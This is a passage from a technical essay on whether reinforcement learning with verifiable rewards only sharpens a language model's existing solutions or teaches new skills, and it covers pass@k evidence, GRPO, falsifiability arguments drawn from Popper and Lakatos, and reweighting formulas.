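# Making the sharpening hypothesis about reinforcement learning in language models falsifiable

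## What do the two sides claim reinforcement learning does?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text, then adapt it to particular uses in post-training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a form of post-training for problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. RLVR is now a central part of training models for mathematics and programming.

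Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) contributes. They compare a model after RLVR with its base model, which is the same model before that training. The base model may be purely pretrained, instruction-tuned (trained further on examples of requests and good responses) or distilled (trained on the outputs of a stronger model). According to the sharpening hypothesis, RLVR only raises the probability of solutions that were already within the base model's reach. According to the new-skill hypothesis, RLVR can also produce solutions or procedures that were out of reach.

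The answer matters for how developers divide compute between pretraining and post-training, which *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes as a high-stakes trade-off. If RLVR can only sharpen, its gains are limited by what the earlier stages put into the model. Under the sharpening hypothesis, an evaluator who samples a base model often enough also sees every ability that RLVR could later bring out, including dangerous ones, whereas under the new-skill hypothesis the same test can miss abilities that RLVR has yet to create. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measurements of the base model that would predict the effects of RLVR before it begins.

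### One step of training

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, write this distribution as π_base(y | x). The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The model's answer is sampled from this distribution, so the same question can get a correct response one time and a wrong one the next.

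Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the current model produces a group of rollouts, or complete attempts. In *DeepSeekMath* a second, learned model scored them. In RLVR an automatic check does so, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout i:

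A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

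This procedure gives some intuitive support to both hypotheses. The model trains only on text it generated, and it has to generate a correct solution before the algorithm can reward it, which favours sharpening. But the update changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so rewarding one solution may alter the model's behaviour on problems it has never solved.

### Pass@k

Both hypotheses predict that average accuracy rises, so it cannot distinguish them. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes a programming problem that the model Codex solved with probability 0.005 per attempt. At that rate, a hundred attempts give a 39% chance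 of at least one success, and a thousand give 99%. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's full set of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

Nobody observes p directly. One could draw k samples and record whether any is correct, but that estimate has high variance. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

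pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections from the n samples that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k = 5. There are C(8, 5) = 56 selections without a correct sample, out of C(10, 5) = 252, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 straight into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 0.67. That shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

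The pass@k figure also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's distribution. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, even though somebody still has to pick out the correct one. A user with no answer key gets little from a model that is right once in 200 tries, so a gain at pass@1 is worth having even if it is pure sharpening.

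### The crossing curves

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to test the sharpening hypothesis in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared purely pretrained models (Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets. They tested on six benchmarks, from the school-level GSM8K to AIME24, which consists of 30 problems from a hard American competition. The largest k was 128 for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 for AMC23 and AIME24. For the Olympiad benchmark, it was 128 with the Qwen models and 1,024 with LLaMA. All models sampled at temperature 0.6, with no worked examples in the prompt.

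The RLVR models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1). As k grew, the base models' scores rose faster and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points above their base models on AIME24 but still fell behind as k grew. The same pattern appeared in code, where the starting models were instruction-tuned or distilled, and in visual mathematics.

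Yue and colleagues also ran their own training to track how both ends of the curve changed. They trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and kept 821 others for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
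| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the held-out problems, single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by about 5 points. The results are less uniform than the paper's summary. On MATH500, the model was a point ahead of its base at k = 256 after 150 steps, and models trained with six different algorithms all beat the base there. The one trained with Reinforce++ was slightly above the base on all three problem sets. These margins are around half a point to a point, and whether gaps that small are meaningful in either direction is a separate statistical question.

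A model can reach a correct final answer by a lucky guess, and more attempts make this more likely. The paper therefore examines the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. The RLVR model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one valid chain. For AIME24, questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly without any reasoning were first removed, which left 18. The base model solved 7 hard problems among these. One case was ambiguous, and 5 of the other 6 had at least one valid chain, compared with 4 of 6 for the RLVR model. The samples are small, but they count against the idea that the base model caught up by guessing.

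They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 problems and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about fifty problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20. The starting model also solved 19 of those 20, all but number 430.

The last piece of evidence is the perplexity of the solutions, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. Yue and colleagues took two AIME24 problems, drew 16 responses from each model, and found that the RLVR model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, in the range of the base model's own more typical output. This evidence is weaker than it looks, both because it covers only two problems and because an average over a long response hides individual steps.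 In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a thousand raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

Yue and colleagues concluded from these results that the reasoning paths of current RLVR models already exist in the base model's distribution, and that the base model sets the bound on what the trained model can do. In their tests, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed above its base model at every k. They limited their conclusion to current RLVR and suggested that better exploration or many-turn interaction with an environment might break the bound. In the slides for their talk at the NeurIPS conference, where the paper was a runner-up for best paper, they added a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a near-frontier model, with the same result. They also used softer wording in places,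 writing that RLVR gains "rarely expand" the boundary and that there are "very few" problems that only the RLVR model solves.

### The two hypotheses in their holders' words

*What Broke & Why* (2026) states the sharpening claim without qualifiers, under the heading "RL sharpens. It does not expand." Its experiment used 30 problems and one Qwen3-14B model trained for 200 steps. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, but the base model was ahead at pass@64. Thirty problems are too few to support such a general claim, though the result agrees with the earlier curves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looks instead at the model's internals, and concludes that RLVR changes the final output distribution but not the internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors.

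The word "sharpening" had a narrower meaning before Yue and colleagues' paper appeared. Huang and colleagues were studying self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own judgement with no outside feedback. They defined sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards responses that score higher on a self-reward, a measure of the model's certainty. Their main example was the log-probability the model already gives to a response. If training maximises that reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the base model, the ideal result is a distribution proportional to π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β), which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. If a model gives a wrong response probability 0.6 and the right one 0.4, then with β = 1 the formula squares both and rescales, and the right response drops to 0.31.

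RLVR would push that model the other way, because its reward comes from an answer key. The argument that self-training cannot create information the model lacks holds for Huang and colleagues' case, but it does not directly apply to RLVR, because each mark from the checker adds a little information from outside. The term "sharpening" is now used more loosely. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), for instance, uses "distribution sharpening" to describe a GRPO run that lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%, a net loss of coverage.

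On the new-skill side, Yuan and colleagues define new skills as "novel reasoning strategies that enable models to solve previously unsolvable problems" by systematically combining capabilities the model already has. They hypothesize that once a model has the elementary skills for a task, RLVR can teach it to compose them, provided that the training problems reward composition. To test this, they taught an instruction-tuned model a set of invented text-manipulation functions one at a time, then applied reinforcement learning to problems that chain two functions together. They attribute Yue and colleagues' curves partly to the benchmarks. They conjecture that RLVR gives a base model little incentive to learn when its pass@k is already high, and that averaging over easy and hard problems then conceals real learning on the hard ones, which they call the "reranking illusion".

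*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) interprets the same curves differently. If continued training on problems that the model already solves lowers pass@256 regardless of what else the model learns, then a fall in the average does not show that the model learned nothing. The paper claims that RLVR does expand the boundary, because some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts become solvable during training. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) claim in *ProRL* that prolonged training uncovers strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling.

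Some recent work takes neither side. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, says that the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. Qu argues that the question can't be answered without specifying the state of the base model. If complete solutions already appear when the model is sampled, RLVR should amplify them. If the model has the component skills but almost never combines them, successful training would do more than sharpen, though RLVR may fail because there are no successes to reward.

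## How can each side explain away any result?

The crossing curves did not end the dispute, and researchers on both sides could keep their positions without making a logical error. A result counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis ruled it out. Neither "RLVR only sharpens" nor "RLVR can teach new skills" rules out much until someone specifies what the base model could already do and what would count as new.

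### Falsifiability and protective assumptions

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be incompatible with some possible observation. His best-known example of a theory that fails this test is Freudian psychoanalysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts how he imagined one man pushing a child into the water to drown it and another diving in to save it. A psychoanalyst can attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, so neither could count against the theory. As a remedy, Popper wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

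Popper also relied on a logical asymmetry. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no failed search refutes "unicorns exist". The sharpening hypothesis is like the claim about swans, because it covers every RLVR run and a single solution beyond the base model's reach would refute it. The new-skill hypothesis says only that RLVR *can* go further, so no number of disappointing runs can refute it. Sharpening therefore seems more testable, but the refuting case is hard to establish, because one has to show that the base model would never produce the solution. "The base model can solve this problem" is also a claim that something exists, and no finite number of failed attempts refutes it.

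Scientists also rarely test a theory on its own. Imre Lakatos, who revised Popper's account, described a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists need to derive any prediction. A failed prediction shows only that at least one of these claims or hypotheses is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), scientists then usually keep the core and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses, which Lakatos called a protective belt. A researcher who tests the sharpening hypothesis with pass@k assumes that k attempts are enough to reveal what the base model can do, that the prompt and temperature suit it, and that the checker accepts only real solutions. A researcher who tests the new-skill hypothesis assumes that training ran long enough, on problems from which the model still had something to learn. Either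 researcher can blame an unwelcome result on one of these assumptions.

Explaining away a contrary result is sometimes justified. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but none was found, and Einstein's theory eventually accounted for the orbit. Popper accepted explanations like the one for Uranus because they led to new predictions that could have failed. Lakatos applied a similar standard to series of theories. He called a series progressive if its revisions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if not.

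### How a new solution becomes an old one

The most general defence of the sharpening hypothesis comes from the way language models compute probabilities. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite text therefore has one too. The base model could in principle have written anything that the RLVR model writes, so the solution "was already there". If that is what the hypothesis means, no experiment can count against it.

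This defence would make pretraining count as mere sharpening too. A program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 produces a particular 1,000-token solution with probability 10^−5000, which is not zero, so by this standard the program already has the solution. The defence would also rule out a distinction that Yue and colleagues need. They hold that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns, yet a distilled model's solutions also had nonzero probability beforehand. They acknowledge that even random tokens would hit on a correct solution if k, the number of samples, were astronomically large, and they reply that their base models succeed at realistic values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. That is a good reply because it replaces "nonzero" with a number of samples that an experiment can exceed.

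The premise is false for the sampling procedure that Yue and colleagues used. They used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which at each step keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. A text that contains a discarded token has zero probability, so the sampler will not produce it at any value of k. A solution can therefore have nonzero probability under the model's full distribution but zero probability under the sampler. Anyone who decides which of the two defines "reachable" after seeing the result can keep the hypothesis from being refuted.

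A more modest defence is to raise k, the number of attempts. A base model that fails in 128 attempts might succeed in 1,024 or 8,192. On a hard graph-colouring task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that a model trained with the *ProRL* method answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, while its base model, which had been distilled from a stronger model, answered 12%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100%, so a defender of sharpening who asked for more attempts would have been right in this case. On two other puzzle types, arc_1d and boxnet, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested, but a defender can still say that doubling that number would close the gap.

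An effect can be real but too small to detect, so a larger k is a legitimate way to look for it. For example, if the earth moves round the sun, nearer stars should shift slightly against farther ones over the year. They do, but the shift was too small for any instrument to detect until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. Raising k becomes a way to avoid refutation when no value would ever count as enough. Researchers can prevent this by agreeing on a limit before they sample. Any particular limit is partly a convention, but Popper thought that every test ends in an agreement to accept some statement about what happened.

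Yuan and colleagues count a new combination of old operations as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) agrees, arguing that RLVR improves sub-tasks the model can already solve and so builds reasoning paths that the base model lacked. A defender of sharpening can accept every measurement in such work and still reply that the base model already had the operations being combined.

The same change in a model can look like sharpening or like a new skill, depending on the length of the problem. Suppose that training raises the probability of completing each step of a problem from 0.5 to 0.9, and that steps succeed independently. On a five-step problem, the base model succeeds in 3% of attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 128 attempts, so the improvement looks like sharpening. On a twenty-step problem, the base model succeeds about once in a million attempts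 and the trained model about once in eight, so the improvement looks like a new skill at any number of attempts researchers normally use. Showing that the base model could already do each step can't settle which description is right, because any proof can be divided into steps small enough for that to be true.

Finally, this side can call a skill dormant once it appears. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a trillion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. Early in training, the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose. They attribute this rise to RL "discovering new reasoning patterns that were dormant during pretraining". Both sides can cite this explanation, one for the word "discovering" and the other for "dormant". Later, they call what the model learned in pretraining "a rigid upper bound" that RL cannot transcend.

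Both statements can be true because they concern different boundaries. Anyone can measure the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, and that share grew. Tang and colleagues offer no separate measurement of the upper bound, so the only evidence that a skill was dormant is that it appeared after training, and calling it dormant adds nothing to that observation. They do make one claim that could fail, which is that RL cannot invent a concept or proof technique absent from the pretraining data. To test this, developers would have to exclude a technique from that data and then look for it after RL.

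### How a failure becomes compatible with new skills

The simplest way for defenders of the new-skill hypothesis to explain away a result is to treat a short run of failures as inability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines capability expansion as requiring at least one problem that the trained agent solves and the base agent cannot solve "at any sampling budget". But its test gave each agent 64 attempts per problem. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 about half the time, so the test cannot establish that the base agent is unable to solve a problem at any budget.

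Zhai and colleagues used RL to train an instruction-tuned model to answer questions with a search tool. They report that RL "meaningfully teaches new capabilities" where one search depends on the result of another. They explain the gain as a reweighting of strategies the base model already had, and add that reweighting can enlarge the set of solvable problems only if the base model "already sparsely contains" strategies that work. But a base model that sparsely contains a working strategy will eventually solve the problem given enough attempts. By their own definition, the problem was already inside the base model's boundary, so RL did not expand it. Their claim is consistent with this explanation only if "cannot solve" means something weaker, such as "does not solve in 64 attempts".

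Papers use "reweighting" to mean different things, so the word alone doesn't show whether a result supports the sharpening hypothesis. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines sharpening as a reweighting that concentrates the model's output around its most probable responses, as Huang and colleagues' formula does. Zhai and colleagues mean a reweighting that favours strategies leading to correct answers, and those strategies may be rare. A reader who sees only the shared word could count their paper as evidence for sharpening, although its abstract states the opposite.

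Greater reliability can also look like a new skill. Most users would say that the graph-colouring model that went from 12% to 96% had learned to colour graphs, because in everyday speech a person who succeeds one time in eight can't really do the task. But the sharpening hypothesis predicts this gain too. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore prefers measures based on repeated attempts, but concedes that even these do not prove that a model has discovered strategies outside the base model's distribution. The concession is fair, though it also gives a defender of sharpening grounds to dismiss pass@k results that count against the hypothesis while still citing those that support it.

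When RLVR yields no newly solved problems, a defender of the new-skill hypothesis can blame the length of training, the choice of problems or the metric. Each complaint has some merit. *ProRL* argues for longer training, and Yuan and colleagues argue that easy benchmarks hide learning on hard problems. But however long a failed run was, a longer one might have succeeded. The choice of problems can also be blamed too readily. Zhai and colleagues, whose trained agent gained nothing overall on mathematics, suggest that these problems lack the structure that would let RL expand the agent's abilities. But they had trained it only on search questions, so there was little reason to expect a gain in mathematics whatever the structure of the problems.

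In each row below, the last column gives a commitment that would have blocked the move, had researchers made it before the experiment.

| Move | Observation | Sharpening reading | New-skill reading | Prior commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to nonzero probability | The RLVR model writes a solution that never appeared in the base model's samples | Its probability was above zero, so it was already there | It was out of practical reach | A minimum probability of success, under stated sampling settings, for a problem to count as within reach |
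| Raise k after a failure | The base model fails in all k attempts and the RLVR model succeeds | More attempts would have found a solution | The base model lacked the ability | One maximum k for both models, with no extension after the results are in |
| Call a composition old | The RLVR model chains operations that the base model could do singly | The parts were old | The combination is the skill | A list of the parts and combinations, with the base model's score on each before training |
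| Call a skill dormant | A behaviour appears during training that the base model had not shown | Pretraining had already put it there | Training created it | A test for dormant skills, run on the base model first, whose negative result counts |
| Treat a few failures as inability | The base model fails in a small number of attempts | The sample is too small | Any later success is an expansion | The success rate that the failures must rule out |
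| Treat reliability as a skill | Pass@1 rises, but pass@k at large k does not | The model solves the same problems in fewer attempts | The model can now do the task | Separate predictions for pass@1 and for pass@k at a stated k |
| Blame the setup for a null result | RLVR yields no newly solved problems | RLVR adds nothing | Training was too short, the problems too easy or the metric wrong | The training length, problem difficulty and metric at which a null result counts as a failure |

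Either side may lose a test because of the limits it committed to. If a defender of sharpening fixes k at 1,024, the base model may miss a solution it would have found on attempt 1,500. Training may also end just before a real gain appears if a defender of new skills fixes its length. In either case, the defender would have to say that the stated version of the hypothesis failed, and propose a new version for the next experiment to test.

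### Setlur and Kumar's conditions

Either side can qualify its claim without evading the evidence. Setlur and Kumar, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2025 blog post that each side is right under certain conditions. They consider the sharpening account "largely true" for training with short token budgets (below 8,192 tokens, for example), narrow data such as AIME problems alone, and rewards of 0 or 1 for the final answer. Under such conditions, they write, training mostly reinforces responses that already work, a "rich-gets-richer" effect that makes responses less varied and shorter. They compare the result to a good prompt and suggest that carefully prompting the base model could often recover the same performance.

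In their view, RL can go beyond this when it teaches a model to chain basic skills within one long response. This can work mainly because the base model may be better at checking a solution than at producing one. A response that proposes an answer, checks it and tries again is then more likely to end correctly than one that stops at the first answer. Training rewards the longer responses, so the model produces more of them and the chains lengthen further. The base model may have been very unlikely to write such a long, coherent chain.

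It is less clear that chaining leads to new solutions. Suppose that each try inside a response succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and that the model always recognises a correct answer. A response with five tries then succeeds 67% of the time. But five separate attempts by the base model would contain a correct answer equally often, so the trained model's pass@1 would only match the base model's pass@5. To pass the limit that Yue and colleagues describe, the later tries must do better because of the earlier ones, for example by using an error that the check revealed. Setlur and Kumar's account allows for this, since the skills to be chained include revising the solution or the plan, but longer responses and a higher pass@1 would not be enough to show it.

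Part of their evidence comes from their own earlier experiments with dense rewards, which score intermediate steps as well as the final answer. With rewards for the final answer only, a model trained on the MATH-12k set rarely solved hard problems that the starting model had not solved at least once in a large sample, and pass@N got worse. With dense rewards, the trained model solved many problems that the starting model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning, had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This supports their condition about rewards, but not quite their conclusion that the strategies were "not in the base model", which again treats a fixed number of failures as inability.

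Whether these conditions are a legitimate limit on the claim or an escape depends on when Setlur and Kumar stated them and on what the conditions predict. Their post appeared about two months after Yue and colleagues published the crossing curves. But they had already seen the difference between final-answer and dense rewards in their own work, so they did not invent that condition to explain the curves away. DeepCoder-14B, one of the coding models behind the curves, is an awkward case for the condition on token budgets, because it and its distilled starting model could both write up to 32,000 tokens per response. The case does not refute Setlur and Kumar, since that limit applied to the evaluation and their condition concerns training. They could also point to the model's 0/1 reward.

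That second reply exposes an ambiguity in the post, which does not make clear whether sharpening requires all three conditions or any one of them. The 0/1 rewards can hardly be enough by themselves, because the chaining argument relies on rewards for a correct final answer, and the post uses it to explain DeepSeek-R1's increasingly long responses. If all three conditions are necessary, a run with a long budget, broad data and 0/1 rewards should be able to go beyond sharpening, and a failure there would count against the account. But Setlur and Kumar claim that chaining should solve hard problems "if done right", which leaves room to excuse such a failure.

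The account does better on new predictions. It implies that a model trained to chain skills should solve more hard problems when it runs for longer than it did in training. The claim that RLVR reweights existing solutions gives no particular reason, by itself, to expect this. Setlur and Kumar had already seen this result in their own experiments, so it counts as a prediction only for other models. Their comparison with prompting is also testable. It is wrong if nobody can find a prompt that brings a base model close to its sharpened version.

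By contrast, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, draws its conditions from results already published. It finds that new abilities appear most reliably when rewards are trustworthy, problems have several checkable steps, and the base model is neither near-random nor near-perfect at the task. These conditions are useful for choosing an experiment, but the survey puts no numbers on "near-random" or "near-perfect", so almost any failure could be said to fall outside the favourable range.

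Setlur and Kumar's mechanism at least gives experimenters something to measure in advance, which is how much better the base model is at checking solutions than at producing them. Setlur and Kumar would still need to specify how large that gap must be, and accept that a run with a large gap, a long token budget and broad data counts against them if it solves no new problems.

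## Which versions of the sharpening hypothesis can be refuted?

The claim that RLVR only raises the probability of solutions "already within the base model's reach" can mean at least three things. It can refer to which solutions are possible at all, which ones appear within a fixed number of attempts, or the exact rule by which training changes probabilities. These versions rule out different observations, so a result can refute one version and still be consistent with another.

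### The strict version

Under the strict version of the hypothesis, RLVR never produces a solution to which the base model gave zero probability. No observation could refute this version, because the softmax function gives every finite text a nonzero probability.

### The budgeted version

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, also consider strict mathematical possibility too weak a standard. They replace it with accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice with finite budgets for sampling, search and optimisation. They call post-training capability elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and capability creation if it enlarges the set.

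Li and Liu picture the base model's behaviours as a landscape. Behaviours in a "basin" appear under ordinary sampling, while those in a "tail" are rare in any single attempt but appear over many attempts. A behaviour behind a "barrier" needs a series of improbable intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or a task with several tool calls. Li and Liu expect reward alone to amplify only behaviours in basins and tails. To cross a barrier, they argue, developers must also change how the model generates its attempts, for example with a search that retains promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information.

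Accessible support can be tested only once someone puts numbers on it. Li and Liu call it a diagnostic concept with no unique estimator. Tails and barriers differ only in degree, because even a solution with twenty improbable steps will appear if the model samples for long enough. If the optimisation budget includes the RLVR run under discussion, everything the run achieves counts as accessible beforehand, so the budget should cover only attempts by the unchanged base model.

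A usable budgeted version might be that if the base model fails all of k attempts at a problem, under stated sampling settings, the RLVR model will not solve that problem in more than a stated share of its attempts. With k = 1,024 and a share of one half, a problem that the base model fails 1,024 times and the trained model solves six times in ten would contradict this version. The threshold has to require reliable success because, if two identical models each solve a problem about once in 1,024 attempts, one will often solve it at least once while the other fails every time. Researchers also need a statistical rule for what to infer from a run of failures.

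### The reweighting version

The reweighting version says that the trained model is a fixed transformation of the base model. The usual candidate comes from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. Let p be the base model's distribution over responses, and suppose that training looks for the distribution q that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p, and β is the price of moving. Li and Liu give the full derivation, which rests on a balance. Giving slightly more probability to a response y earns r(x, y) in reward and costs β × (log[q(y | x)/p(y | x)] + 1) in penalty. At the optimum, reward minus cost must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the total. So log(q/p) equals r/β plus a constant, and

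q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β), leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales. All correct solutions get the same factor, so their odds relative to one another stay fixed. If the base model solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry, the trained model should too. The formula also fixes how the success rate changes. If the base model solves a problem with probability s and the trained model with probability s′, then

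s′/(1 − s′) = e^(1/β) × s/(1 − s)

so the log-odds of success rise by 1/β on every problem. With β = 0.1 the odds grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A base success rate of 0.001 becomes about 0.96, and a rate of 0.000001 becomes about 0.02. With β = 0.05, that one-in-a-million rate would become 0.998.

An experimenter can test the formula without knowing β. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.10 to 0.50, which multiplies the odds of success by nine. A problem that started at 0.01 should then end at about 0.08. If it ends at 0.9, the formula is wrong for that run.

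The formula also implies that pass@k never falls. The success rate rises on every problem that the base model solves only some of the time, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts also rises, for any k. In Yue and colleagues' training run, however, pass@256 fell even on the training problems. The crossing pass@k curves, which are the best-known evidence for sharpening, are therefore evidence against this version of the hypothesis.

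A result can also refute the budgeted version while matching what the reweighting version predicts. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts in a test, but with β = 0.1, the reweighting formula raises its success rate to 69%.

As β approaches 0, the factor e^(1/β) grows without limit, and any nonzero success rate can rise to 1. The trained model then behaves like the base model with its wrong answers removed. The hypothesis no longer rules out any particular rise in accuracy, and its only distinctive prediction is that the mix of correct solutions should match the mix among the base model's own correct attempts. Testing this would require sorting correct solutions by method for each problem and comparing the shares in the two models. That takes much more work than counting correct answers, and on a hard problem the base model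 may produce only a few correct attempts to sort.

### Why real training departs from the formula

RLVR does not solve the optimisation problem exactly, because training stops after some hundreds or thousands of steps and can reward only the solutions that the model samples. If the base model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.09 and by a rare one with probability 0.01, a group of eight rollouts includes the common method about half the time and the rare one about 8% of the time. More sampling would not fully remove the common method's advantage. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per response, an ordinary gradient step raises the score of each correct response in proportion to its current probability, so the common method's score rises nine times as much.

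The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes a method more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on another, where a different method worked better. Many training recipes also omit the penalty, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* notes. With β at 0, every distribution that puts all its probability on correct responses earns the maximum reward. The objective then no longer favours the base model's mix of correct responses, and the final mix depends on the path training took.

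Some runs in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* appear to fall far short of the ideal. With β = 0.01, the formula multiplies the odds of success by e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B solved 87.5% of the MATH-500 test problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the formula would make success on all of those almost certain. After training with that penalty, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.3% to 64.0%. The comparison is loose because the formula strictly applies to the problems used in training, but a shortfall this large suggests that the penalty was not the main limit on the model's accuracy.

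A defender of the sharpening hypothesis can claim instead that RLVR is approximately a reweighting. This is reasonable as long as the defender says in advance how far the mix of solutions can shift, or how uneven the changes in log-odds can be, before the approximation counts as having failed.

### Can sampling alone reproduce the gains?

Researchers have also tested sharpening less directly, by looking for a substitute for RLVR that uses no answer key. If such a substitute matches RLVR on a set of problems, then RLVR's gain on those problems required no information beyond what the base model already had.

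If the substitute matches the RLVR run, the result supports sharpening only on the tasks tested. When the base model can already solve nearly every problem in a test within a few attempts, a new skill can barely raise the score, so the substitute could match even an RLVR run that taught one. Two methods with the same average score can also solve different problems, or solve the same problems in different ways.

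In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to match RLVR by changing only how they sampled from the base model. They targeted the power distribution, which is proportional to p(y | x)^α and has the same form as Huang and colleagues' formula for self-improvement. Karan and Du set α = 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Unlike the reward formula, the power distribution changes the relative probabilities of correct solutions.

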